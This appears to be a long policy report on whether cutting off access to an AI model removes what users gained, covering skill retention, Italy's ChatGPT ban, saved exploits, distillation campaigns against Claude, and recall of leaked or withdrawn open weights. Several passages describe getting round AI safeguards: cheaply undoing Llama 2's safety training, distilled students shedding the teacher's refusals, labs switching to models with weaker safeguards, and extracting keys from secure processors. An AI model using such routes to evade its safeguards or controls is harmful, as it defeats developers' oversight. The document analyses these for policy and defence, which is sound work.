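Most people in these studies wanted to finish an assignment or earn a small payment. A user determined to learn could spend months asking for explanations, attempting problems alone and having the model check their answers. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equal gains among adults preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It didn't include people who practised alone, or measure whether the gains lasted. Still, people who want to learn a skill can do so while using a model.

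Users with more prior knowledge may keep more of what they gained. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to notice what was good about a draft. If the same holds in dangerous fields, trained people, who need the least help to begin with, would keep the most after a cut-off. But legal drafting is very different from work in those fields, so the study is only weak evidence for this.

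Even a good AI tutor may not add much to what students learn. *One Click Away* reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach students rather than give answers. The gains in maths were small and similar to those from Khan Academy's practice exercises without AI. But the students were in remedial lessons during the school day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who study a subject because they badly want to use it.

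A determined user might also have no interest in learning. For example, a user who wants a working program can have the model write it and keep the file without learning to write another. For those who do want to learn, explanations may not be enough for physical work. The British scientists knew how a bomb worked but couldn't cast its parts. A provider's safeguards should also block lessons in the most dangerous subjects, so the user would have to piece them together from whatever a jailbreak produced.

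The classroom averages therefore probably understate what a motivated learner keeps, at least for skills a person can practise on a computer. The gap between motivated and average learners may be smaller for laboratory work, because neither can get much hands-on practice from a chatbot. Either could also lose the skill through lack of practice, as Lockheed's workforce did when production slowed.

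### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from Saturday 1 April 2023 until late that month. People across the country lost official access to a model that some were already using at work. Programmers' activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, provides a daily record of their work after the block began.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all. On the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a release (a finished version of their software). From the third day, they found no significant difference.

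Italians meanwhile started looking for ways around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides users' locations, rose about 9 percent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers probably lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then worked as before.

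The evidence for a quick response is more convincing than the evidence that output halved. Even before the ban, these users had only about a 2.4 percent chance of publishing a release on a given day, and broader measures of output did not fall significantly. The researchers have since replaced that analysis with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, though users in Italy closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks).

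Less experienced users did slightly better during the ban. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on its first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT often made programming mistakes in 2023, and beginners may have struggled to spot them. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. Today's models are much better at writing code, so losing one now could hurt beginners more.

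The Italian data can't separate the effect of what programmers had learned from the effect of the tools they could still use. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban, as did rival chatbots. The searches also don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. But a jump in searches on the first working day suggests that determined users start to get around a national block very soon after it begins.

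A VPN couldn't have restored access to Fable in June 2026 because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. If the company had blocked only people who appeared to be abroad, the methods used in Italy might have worked within days. Telling people not to use AI may not stop them. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, about 25 to 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

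### Files that outlast the account

Experiments on skill leave out much of what real users keep, because the researchers test people without their saved work. A former user can still open their saved code, plans and findings, and with enough saved answers they might train another model. These files don't fade as memory does, but they can become less useful as the world changes.

| Saved output | What makes it less useful | Who can bring this about |
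|---|---|---|
| A working program | Changes in the software it depends on | The makers of that software, usually without meaning to |
| A plan | New prices, staff, routes or defences | The people or organisation the plan concerns |
| A secret software flaw, or code that exploits it | A repair installed on the target's machines | The software's maker and whoever runs the machines |
| A correct finding about biology | Nothing makes it untrue, but treatments and detection can reduce the harm | Researchers and health authorities, usually slowly |

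How long a saved program lasts also depends on its owner's skill. When a change in other software stops the program working, someone has to find the error. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who had used AI did especially badly at finding errors compared with those who had worked without it. A user who delegated all the programming may therefore be unable to fix the program, while someone who learned from the model can keep adapting it.

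### How long does a software flaw stay useful?

Attackers prize zero-days, flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about and so can't repair. In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a group that searched for them. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), 40 percent were still unknown to the public. After someone found a flaw, writing working code to exploit it took a median of 22 days.

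Those flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter of them lasted less than 1.51 years, but another quarter lasted more than 9.5. A simple model gives a feel for these numbers. Suppose every secret flaw has the same chance of discovery each year, however long it has already lasted. After $t$ years, the share still secret is then

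$$e^{-t/6.9}$$

Under the model, a quarter of the flaws would no longer be secret after 2.0 years and a quarter would still be secret after 9.6, which is fairly close to what RAND found. If someone saved 100 such flaws, about 87 would still be secret after a year and 48 after five years. Closing the person's account would do little about the flaws already in their files.

These figures are out of date. They come from a time when people did most of the searching, and from one group, which may have kept the flaws it thought others would miss. An AI user's secret is also less secure than a human expert's, because a defender can give the same model the same program and may find the same flaw. AI should therefore raise the collision rate, which *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines as the share of flaws that others find and disclose in a given period.

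In roughly two months, members of Project Glasswing found about fifty times as many serious flaws as RAND had in its whole collection. If defenders now found flaws ten times as fast as in RAND's data (a rate invented for illustration), a flaw would stay secret for about eight months on average, and only 23 of the 100 saved flaws would still be secret after a year. The true change could be larger or smaller, and will vary from program to program. Flaws in old software that nobody examines could stay secret for as long as before.

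After a software flaw is discovered, attackers can still exploit it on any system until the software's maker writes a repair and the people running that system install it. Attackers can also learn where to look from the announcement of the repair. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public. The flaw then becomes less useful to them as people repair or replace their systems. A saved exploit can therefore still work after the account used to produce it is closed and the flaw is public.

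The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how quickly people can now respond to software flaws when they take them seriously. The developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had reported the flaws after using OpenAI and Google models to examine the code. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites because they feared attacks.

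Five days after the fixes came out, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. Saved code for attacking these flaws would have been useless against a properly repaired site, but would still work against one whose owner hadn't installed the fix. PHP also had many people working on the emergency at once, and the maker of an obscure factory controller might not have that much help.

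After a cut-off, a provider could search its logs for unknown software flaws and privately report them to the makers. Once people had installed the fixes, the former user's files on those flaws would be of little use. The provider could do this without finding the user or asking them to delete anything, though it would have to keep and read sensitive logs. Machines that nobody updates would remain vulnerable.

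### Knowledge without a patch

If a model gave someone a correct answer about a dangerous pathogen, the answer would probably still be correct in twenty years, because no repair can make knowledge of biology obsolete.

Society can reduce the harm such knowledge might cause. Researchers can develop vaccines and treatments, health authorities can watch for unusual outbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. These defences are worthwhile, but they can take years and protect people only where somebody has put them in place.

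An attacker with working exploit code may only need to run it, but has to do so before the target installs a patch. Someone with saved biological instructions may still lack the laboratory skill to carry them out, but can spend years acquiring that skill or looking for someone who has it. Switching off the model may therefore delay the use of those instructions without ever making them harmless.

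### The test nobody seems to have run

No published study of AI help with dangerous tasks appears to have tested people again after they lost the model. In early 2024, for example, OpenAI gave 100 biologists and biology students questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. The study measured how much the model helped while people were using it, which is what a developer needs to know before release, but didn't test what they could still do a month after losing access.

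Researchers could fill this gap by testing people on harmless substitutes, such as a standard laboratory technique or a hacking exercise on a practice network. One group would practise with a model, a second would work from ordinary sources and a third would get no practice. Some weeks later, researchers would retest all three groups, letting half of the people in the first two use their saved files. Comparing the model users with the group that had no practice would show whether they had gained anything, and comparing people with and without their files would show how much of that gain depended on the files rather than on what they remembered.

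## Does closing accounts stop a rival model trained on the outputs?

A former user who has saved enough of a model's answers can train another model on them. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese AI companies of doing this with Claude and other American models. Closing a company's accounts doesn't affect a model it has already trained, but may slow down the next one.

### How one model learns from another

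Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The method is common and often legitimate, since developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The accusations concern companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

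A lab starts by writing prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as finding the fault in a program. It sends them to the teacher and saves each answer beside its prompt. After throwing out the bad answers, it trains the student on the rest. For each position in an answer, the student estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the prompt and the words so far. Training adjusts the student's weights, $\theta$, to make the teacher's actual words more likely, by reducing

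$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is word number $t$ of the teacher's answer. If the student gives the teacher's next word a 10 percent chance, that word adds 2.3 to the sum. Once training has raised the chance to 80 percent, the same word adds only 0.2. After training on enough examples, the student also answers new prompts of the same kind much as the teacher would.

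Labs especially want the teacher model's reasoning, because a student model trained on it can learn the steps as well as the result. They can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts at problems, then train the student to favour whatever earned high grades.

### What a ban leaves behind

The training formula uses only the teacher's saved outputs. Once a lab has these on its own disks, it can train the student without sending another request, and can reuse them for later students. The finished student is a separate file of weights on the lab's computers. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers using the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train smaller models that can run locally, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can switch off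 those smaller models. If a lab publishes its student's weights, other people can copy them too.

A ban ends anything that needs continued access to the teacher model, such as grading. Anthropic alleges in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that Moonshot silently passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if its own Kimi model had written them. If Anthropic cut off the accounts, Moonshot would have to answer those customers itself, but a Kimi model trained on the replies would work as before.

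The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights or the methods its developer used to build it. It learns only from the behaviour that the lab's prompts drew out, so it may do well on tests that resemble those prompts and worse elsewhere. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios was careful to say that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The student also doesn't improve when the developer releases a better teacher, so a lab that relies on distillation has to query each new teacher to keep up.

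The teacher model's safeguards don't carry over to the student, according to Anthropic. This makes sense, because a lab collecting useful answers has no reason to keep the refusals, and the filters around Claude are separate systems that aren't copied with its answers. Anthropic also says that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested answers contained little about those subjects. It argues that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. Its report includes no figures for this, and Anthropic has an interest in making distillation sound dangerous. But if the finding is right, a provider can't assume that a student is harmless just because the harvested answers contained little about dangerous subjects.

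### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. MiniMax could have kept using the older Claude, so it evidently thought the newer model's answers were more useful for training.

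In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators accusing Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of a larger campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges. The September report gave much higher numbers. Anthropic watched the companies for different lengths of time, so the last column below divides each figure by the length of its period.

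| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) rounds this to nearly 200 million and says Anthropic "intercepted" them. Anthropic itself says "observed", which is a weaker claim because a company can observe an exchange without blocking the answer. The labs may therefore have kept many of these answers.

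Publicly accusing Alibaba doesn't seem to have stopped it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic's June letter covered 22 April to 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, Alibaba must have generated at least 122 million exchanges between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. But the later total may also include earlier traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba only after sending the letter.

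On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but did not say the government had ordered it.

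### Banned accounts and their replacements

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers with large stocks of fake accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says that after it banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. The advisory describes systems that switch to another route automatically when a provider blocks one.

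Uren draws on Zilan Qian's study of this grey market. The resellers supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity papers. If those fail, agents travel to poor countries to recruit people who can pass an in-person check. Most customers are students, programmers and other ordinary users, who may pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell their customers' conversations to companies that train models.

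A lab can therefore collect Claude's answers without an account that Anthropic could close. According to Anthropic, another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts this way, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. To cut off that supply, Anthropic would have to find every reseller, and it still couldn't recall the transcripts they had already sold.

In July, Uren predicted that the grey market would adjust to anything short of an outright ban. Uren thought the June export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have prevented distillation, but only by stopping everyone from using the models. Even this overstates the shutdown's effect, because Alibaba was copying Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Anthropic kept running throughout, and Zhipu spent ten days in June collecting reasoning from Opus 4.8.

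### What changed when providers tightened their defences

Anthropic has since worked harder to make each answer less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and classifiers block requests that look like part of a harvesting campaign. Owners of suspicious accounts may have to verify their identity. Providers also share information about the campaigns they detect.

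The agencies suggested going further by subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That's a serious drawback, especially for someone relying on the answers for medical or security work. All these defences have the advantage of acting while the provider still controls what the lab receives.

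Some safeguards seem to work. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but, according to Anthropic, gave up because of Fable's safeguards. In October Anthropic reported that its new measures left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to harvest, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic also said they were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same proportional drop. It called these results early, and it can count only the harvesting it detects, so a lab that disguised its harvesting better would look like one that had stopped.

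Reports from the Chinese side make the claim more credible. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The News International reports that the American companies' defences had already delayed its development, and that Z.ai released a smaller interim model, GLM-5.4, instead. By late November, Z.ai was aiming to release GLM-5.5 at the end of the year, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), which notes that all of this comes from insiders.

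According to The News International, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that the company was about three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if it lost distillation completely. By that estimate, a complete cut-off would put DeepSeek another three to six months behind, though its existing models would not get worse.

The estimate also implies that DeepSeek would keep improving. If it could make no progress without answers from American models, it would fall another month behind every month, and the gap would soon exceed nine months. But the figure reached the public through unnamed sources, and staff who want more money or computing power have a reason to give a pessimistic estimate.

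A delay of three to six months could still be valuable, because software makers could use the best American models to find and fix flaws before a comparable Chinese model is available.

### Separating the chip rule from the crackdown

On 19 November, while these delays were becoming known, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule on computing power. Chinese labs had been using American chips without importing them by renting them in data centres abroad. Cornelißen explains that under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre outside the United States if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

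The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the chip rule and the distillation crackdown as a combined threat, which fairly describes what the companies face. But only the crackdown is evidence about withdrawing access to a model. We can roughly separate the two using the reports.

| Reported effect | Cause given or assumed |
|---|---|
| Defences held up development of GLM-5.5, planned for November | Distillation crackdown |
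| GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later | Chip rule, on top of the earlier delay |
| DeepSeek's lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 | Complete loss of distillation |
| Moonshot's interval between major models could grow from 6 months to 12 or more | Complete loss of overseas computing |

Moonshot's figure comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, which is unrelated to Claude's answers. The nine-month estimate is easier to misread because Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it in a headline that also blames export controls. DeepSeek's researchers made the estimate the month before the rule took effect and tied it to distillation.

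The two measures also affect each other. Distillation saves computing power, so losing it hurts a lab more when chips are scarce. But the lab also needs chips to train a student model, as Anthropic pointed out in February, so a shortage limits what it can do with the answers it has already saved. Adding together the delays from each measure could therefore give the wrong total.

### The turn to Gemini

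In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their defences. The report relies on unnamed people with direct knowledge. It fits what Anthropic saw when Zhipu gave up on Fable. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's top model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

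The labs' move from Claude and GPT to Gemini suggests that the crackdown worked, since they would have had little reason to switch if they could still easily collect outputs from Claude and GPT. It also means that DeepSeek's nine-month estimate may not hold, because it assumed that labs would lose distillation completely. How much the labs gain from the switch depends on how well Gemini's outputs teach the abilities they want, mainly coding and long autonomous tasks. A lab may also have to write new prompts and find new ways to extract the reasoning, which could delay it by some weeks even if Gemini is a good substitute.

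Google could tighten its defences too, and the labs would then look for the next-best teacher. A provider acting alone can protect its own model's answers, but it can't keep a general ability, such as good programming, from a lab that can learn it from another company's model. Every company with a good enough teacher would have to act at about the same time to prevent that. They couldn't do much about teachers whose weights are already public, though a lab that learned only from those would probably stay further behind.

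### How much does distillation contribute?

The US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. In February Anthropic said the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published a measurement that supports such strong claims. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures count exchanges with American models but don't show how much distillation matters to China's AI industry as a whole. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) calls the prevalence and effect of distillation uncertain.

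There are good reasons to suspect that Anthropic exaggerated. It competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. China's progress under those controls might suggest that they don't work, and Anthropic used distillation to argue that they do. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in February also seem far too few to explain a leading model. A student model needs a lot of its own training before it can learn much from a teacher model, and the lab has to supply the engineers and computing power for that.

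The low count for DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only what Anthropic had detected on Claude by February, and the agencies say DeepSeek also used GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic says it achieved significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so a lab may not need many. Anthropic also reported in September that DeepSeek was generating more than five times the February total in an average day.

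AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) says that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. This evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic, and people writing a patent or a job advertisement have no reason to help Anthropic's case. The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much worse the resulting models would have been without it.

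The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's best-known figure, a training cost of $5.6 million. According to The Next Web, they claim the figure leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek gained through distillation. If so, the model cost more to develop than the figure suggests, but we still don't know how much of its ability came from the teacher model.

None of the three accused labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and none of the six answered The Next Web in September. China's commerce ministry did respond, calling the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", and an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation isn't illegal and is common in other countries. Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a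 trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) adds that current export controls don't cover it. But using fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which Anthropic also alleges, would be wrong whatever the law says about training.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is a rough comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* that several smaller Chinese companies, all of them on Anthropic's list, have since overtaken it. This suggests that distillation helps, because ByteDance is much bigger than most of them. ByteDance's case also suggests that a company can build competitive models without distillation. But one company is a small sample, and ByteDance may have fallen behind for other reasons.

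Comparing ByteDance with other Chinese companies during 2027 could also help separate the effects of the crackdown from those of the chip rule. The chip rule applies to all Chinese companies, but losing distillation should hurt only those that relied on it. The crackdown is the more likely cause if their models fall behind ByteDance's, and the chip rule is more likely if they all fall behind the Americans together. The comparison would be imperfect because ByteDance can afford computing power that a smaller lab can't, and it would show very little if everyone else is still training on Gemini's outputs.

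## Can copies of a model's weights be recalled or made to expire?

Nobody has found a dependable way to take back an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The downloader has the model itself, rather than an imitation like the one a lab gets by distilling Claude. The developer can delete the official page, and a court can order a known holder to delete a copy. Engineers have also designed ways to make weights work only with permission, but a developer would have to build these in before the file left its control.

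### Why a downloaded model keeps working

To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and does a long series of calculations on them using the weights. Someone who has downloaded the weights and a program to run them can do this offline on their own machine, so the developer never receives a request that it could refuse.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how developers could restrict a hosted model that proves dangerous after release. It leaves out open-source models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

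Anyone who holds a copy can also alter it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The holder can then upload the altered version for others to copy, so people may end up using a model quite different from the one the developer tested.

Recall is more realistic when a developer has given the weights only to a few cloud companies. The developer knows who they are and can write deletion and inspection requirements into their contracts. Once anyone can download the file, the developer has no complete list of people to ask to delete it.

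### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for it and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

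Meta could still send copyright notices to ordinary websites. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub one about a repository called llama-dl, and GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in its network of copies. This probably made LLaMA harder to find, but it didn't affect BitTorrent or files people had already saved.

In June, the two senators who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and giving researchers access that way. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for public download that July.

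The leaked LLaMA files still work, but hardly anyone has a reason to use them because much better models are now free. Old weights lose value when people want the best tool available, but weights that can already do something dangerous remain just as dangerous however good newer models get.

### What remained of VibeVoice

A more recent example is VibeVoice, a speech model that Microsoft released on 25 August 2025. It could turn a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers and imitate a voice from a recording. On 5 September, Microsoft announced that it had removed the code after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" (*VibeVoice*, 2025). Microsoft also took the larger version of the model off Hugging Face.

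The public had been able to download VibeVoice for less than two weeks. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page offering copies of the whole model family, records that another user had uploaded the full release of the larger model by 4 September.

| Part of the release | What Microsoft did | What people could still get |
|---|---|---|
| Code for generating speech | Removed it from GitHub | A version that other programmers had restored |
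| Larger model, 17.6 gigabytes | Removed it from Hugging Face | Several copies uploaded by users |
| Smaller model, 5.4 gigabytes | Kept a link to the weights but disabled the online demonstration | The official weights, and copies |

After Microsoft withdrew the model, volunteers took over some of its maintenance and made it easier to use. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, still online in August 2026, is a compressed version that needs about 13 gigabytes of memory on a gaming graphics card. In a quick test, it produced 52 seconds of speech in roughly nine seconds.

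Some of the original safeguards may have survived. AEmotion Studio says the weights still produce a hidden watermark and a spoken notice that AI made the recording. It also lists Microsoft's request logging as built into the weights, but that can't be right, because weights are only numbers and can't record requests.

Faster withdrawals have failed too. In April 2024 Microsoft deleted its language model WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it because staff had forgotten a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again. Microsoft has since removed Mage-Flow, an image generator it released in July 2026. The uploader M-vdBerg offers a copy in *Mage-Flow*, says it is unmodified, and promises to delete it if a rights holder asks.

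That promise shows that takedown requests can have some effect. Most people look for models on a few large sites, so removing the copies there would keep casual users from getting the model. It wouldn't stop someone who had already downloaded the file or was willing to search for it elsewhere.

### What a court can order

A developer can end a licence only on the terms it chose at release. Microsoft published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the work and has no clause for recalling it. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* cites that permission and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a complaint.

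A stricter licence gives the developer more power over people it can find and sue. Moonshot attached one to its open-weight Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A company with offices and customers has good reason to obey it, but an anonymous criminal can ignore it. People who got LLaMA through 4chan had never agreed to Meta's licence, so Meta had to rely on copyright against them. Lawyers dispute whether copyright covers weights, because a training program produces the numbers.

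A government can order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this to companies that built models with data they obtained wrongly. It first used the remedy in 2019, against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, to delete any model developed even partly with its users' biometric information, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*. The company had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The order also imposed reporting and compliance duties for twenty years.

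WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's information without their parents' consent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

Little is publicly known about how well companies have complied. Everalbum had to submit a report after a year, and the FTC promised to publish it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. But a report or a sworn statement is the company's own account. A hidden copy could survive, as it could when a departing employee takes files. The company's engineers could also train a replacement on lawful data.

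The FTC may now be losing interest in the remedy. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that the agency's settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas did not require them to delete any data. Mark Meador, an FTC official, said that all options were still available but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

Deletion orders suit a model that one known company keeps to itself, but they would do little about one that thousands of strangers, many of them abroad, have downloaded. China's government seems to have accepted a similar limit in the export controls it proposed in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers.

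### Weights and chips that need permission

A developer could keep some control over a copy by encrypting the weights. The customer would need a processor with a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. Before sending the key, the developer's server would check that the processor was genuine and running an approved program. That program would erase the key after, say, a week, and the developer could end access by refusing to send it again.

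Much of this technology is already in use. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported sealed processing since the H100, and cloud companies rent them to customers who want to hide private data from the cloud company. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models to run in customers' own data centres on Nvidia machines with this protection. Using the same protection to make a closed model's weights expire on a customer's site would be a fairly small further step.

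Encrypting weights so that only secure hardware can read them doesn't suit open-weight models, because people want those partly to inspect and change them. The protection can also fail against an owner who attacks the hardware. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from secured Intel and AMD processors. If an owner recovers the readable weights, the developer can no longer make that copy expire.

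Another proposal puts the licence in the chip. The chip would do a fixed amount of work and then stop until its owner entered a new code signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. Because the licence would count work instead of days, the owner couldn't extend it by turning back a clock. Like short-lived website certificates, the licence would lapse without anyone sending a revocation notice. But a chip's owner may try to defeat the check, whereas people want their browsers to reject expired certificates.

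No leading AI chip is known to work this way. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them, though it also had sales to protect. Chips already in use would lack the lock, so a regulator would have to wait years for them to wear out or become outdated. An expired licence would also stop all the chip's harmless work, unless the chip could recognise a forbidden model.

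Licensed chips would have more effect on very large models than on small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them in memory takes 18 H100 chips. Few people own that much equipment, and a regulator could probably identify many of those who do. The compressed VibeVoice fits on one gaming card, so controlling it would require locks in consumer electronics as well.

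### Can training remove an ability for good?

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and the knowledge needed to answer them often stays in the weights. That helps explain why Lermen and colleagues could undo safety training so cheaply. Developers also try to remove the knowledge through unlearning, which trains the model further until it does badly on a dangerous subject. Someone with a copy of the weights can then try to restore the ability by training the model on that subject again.

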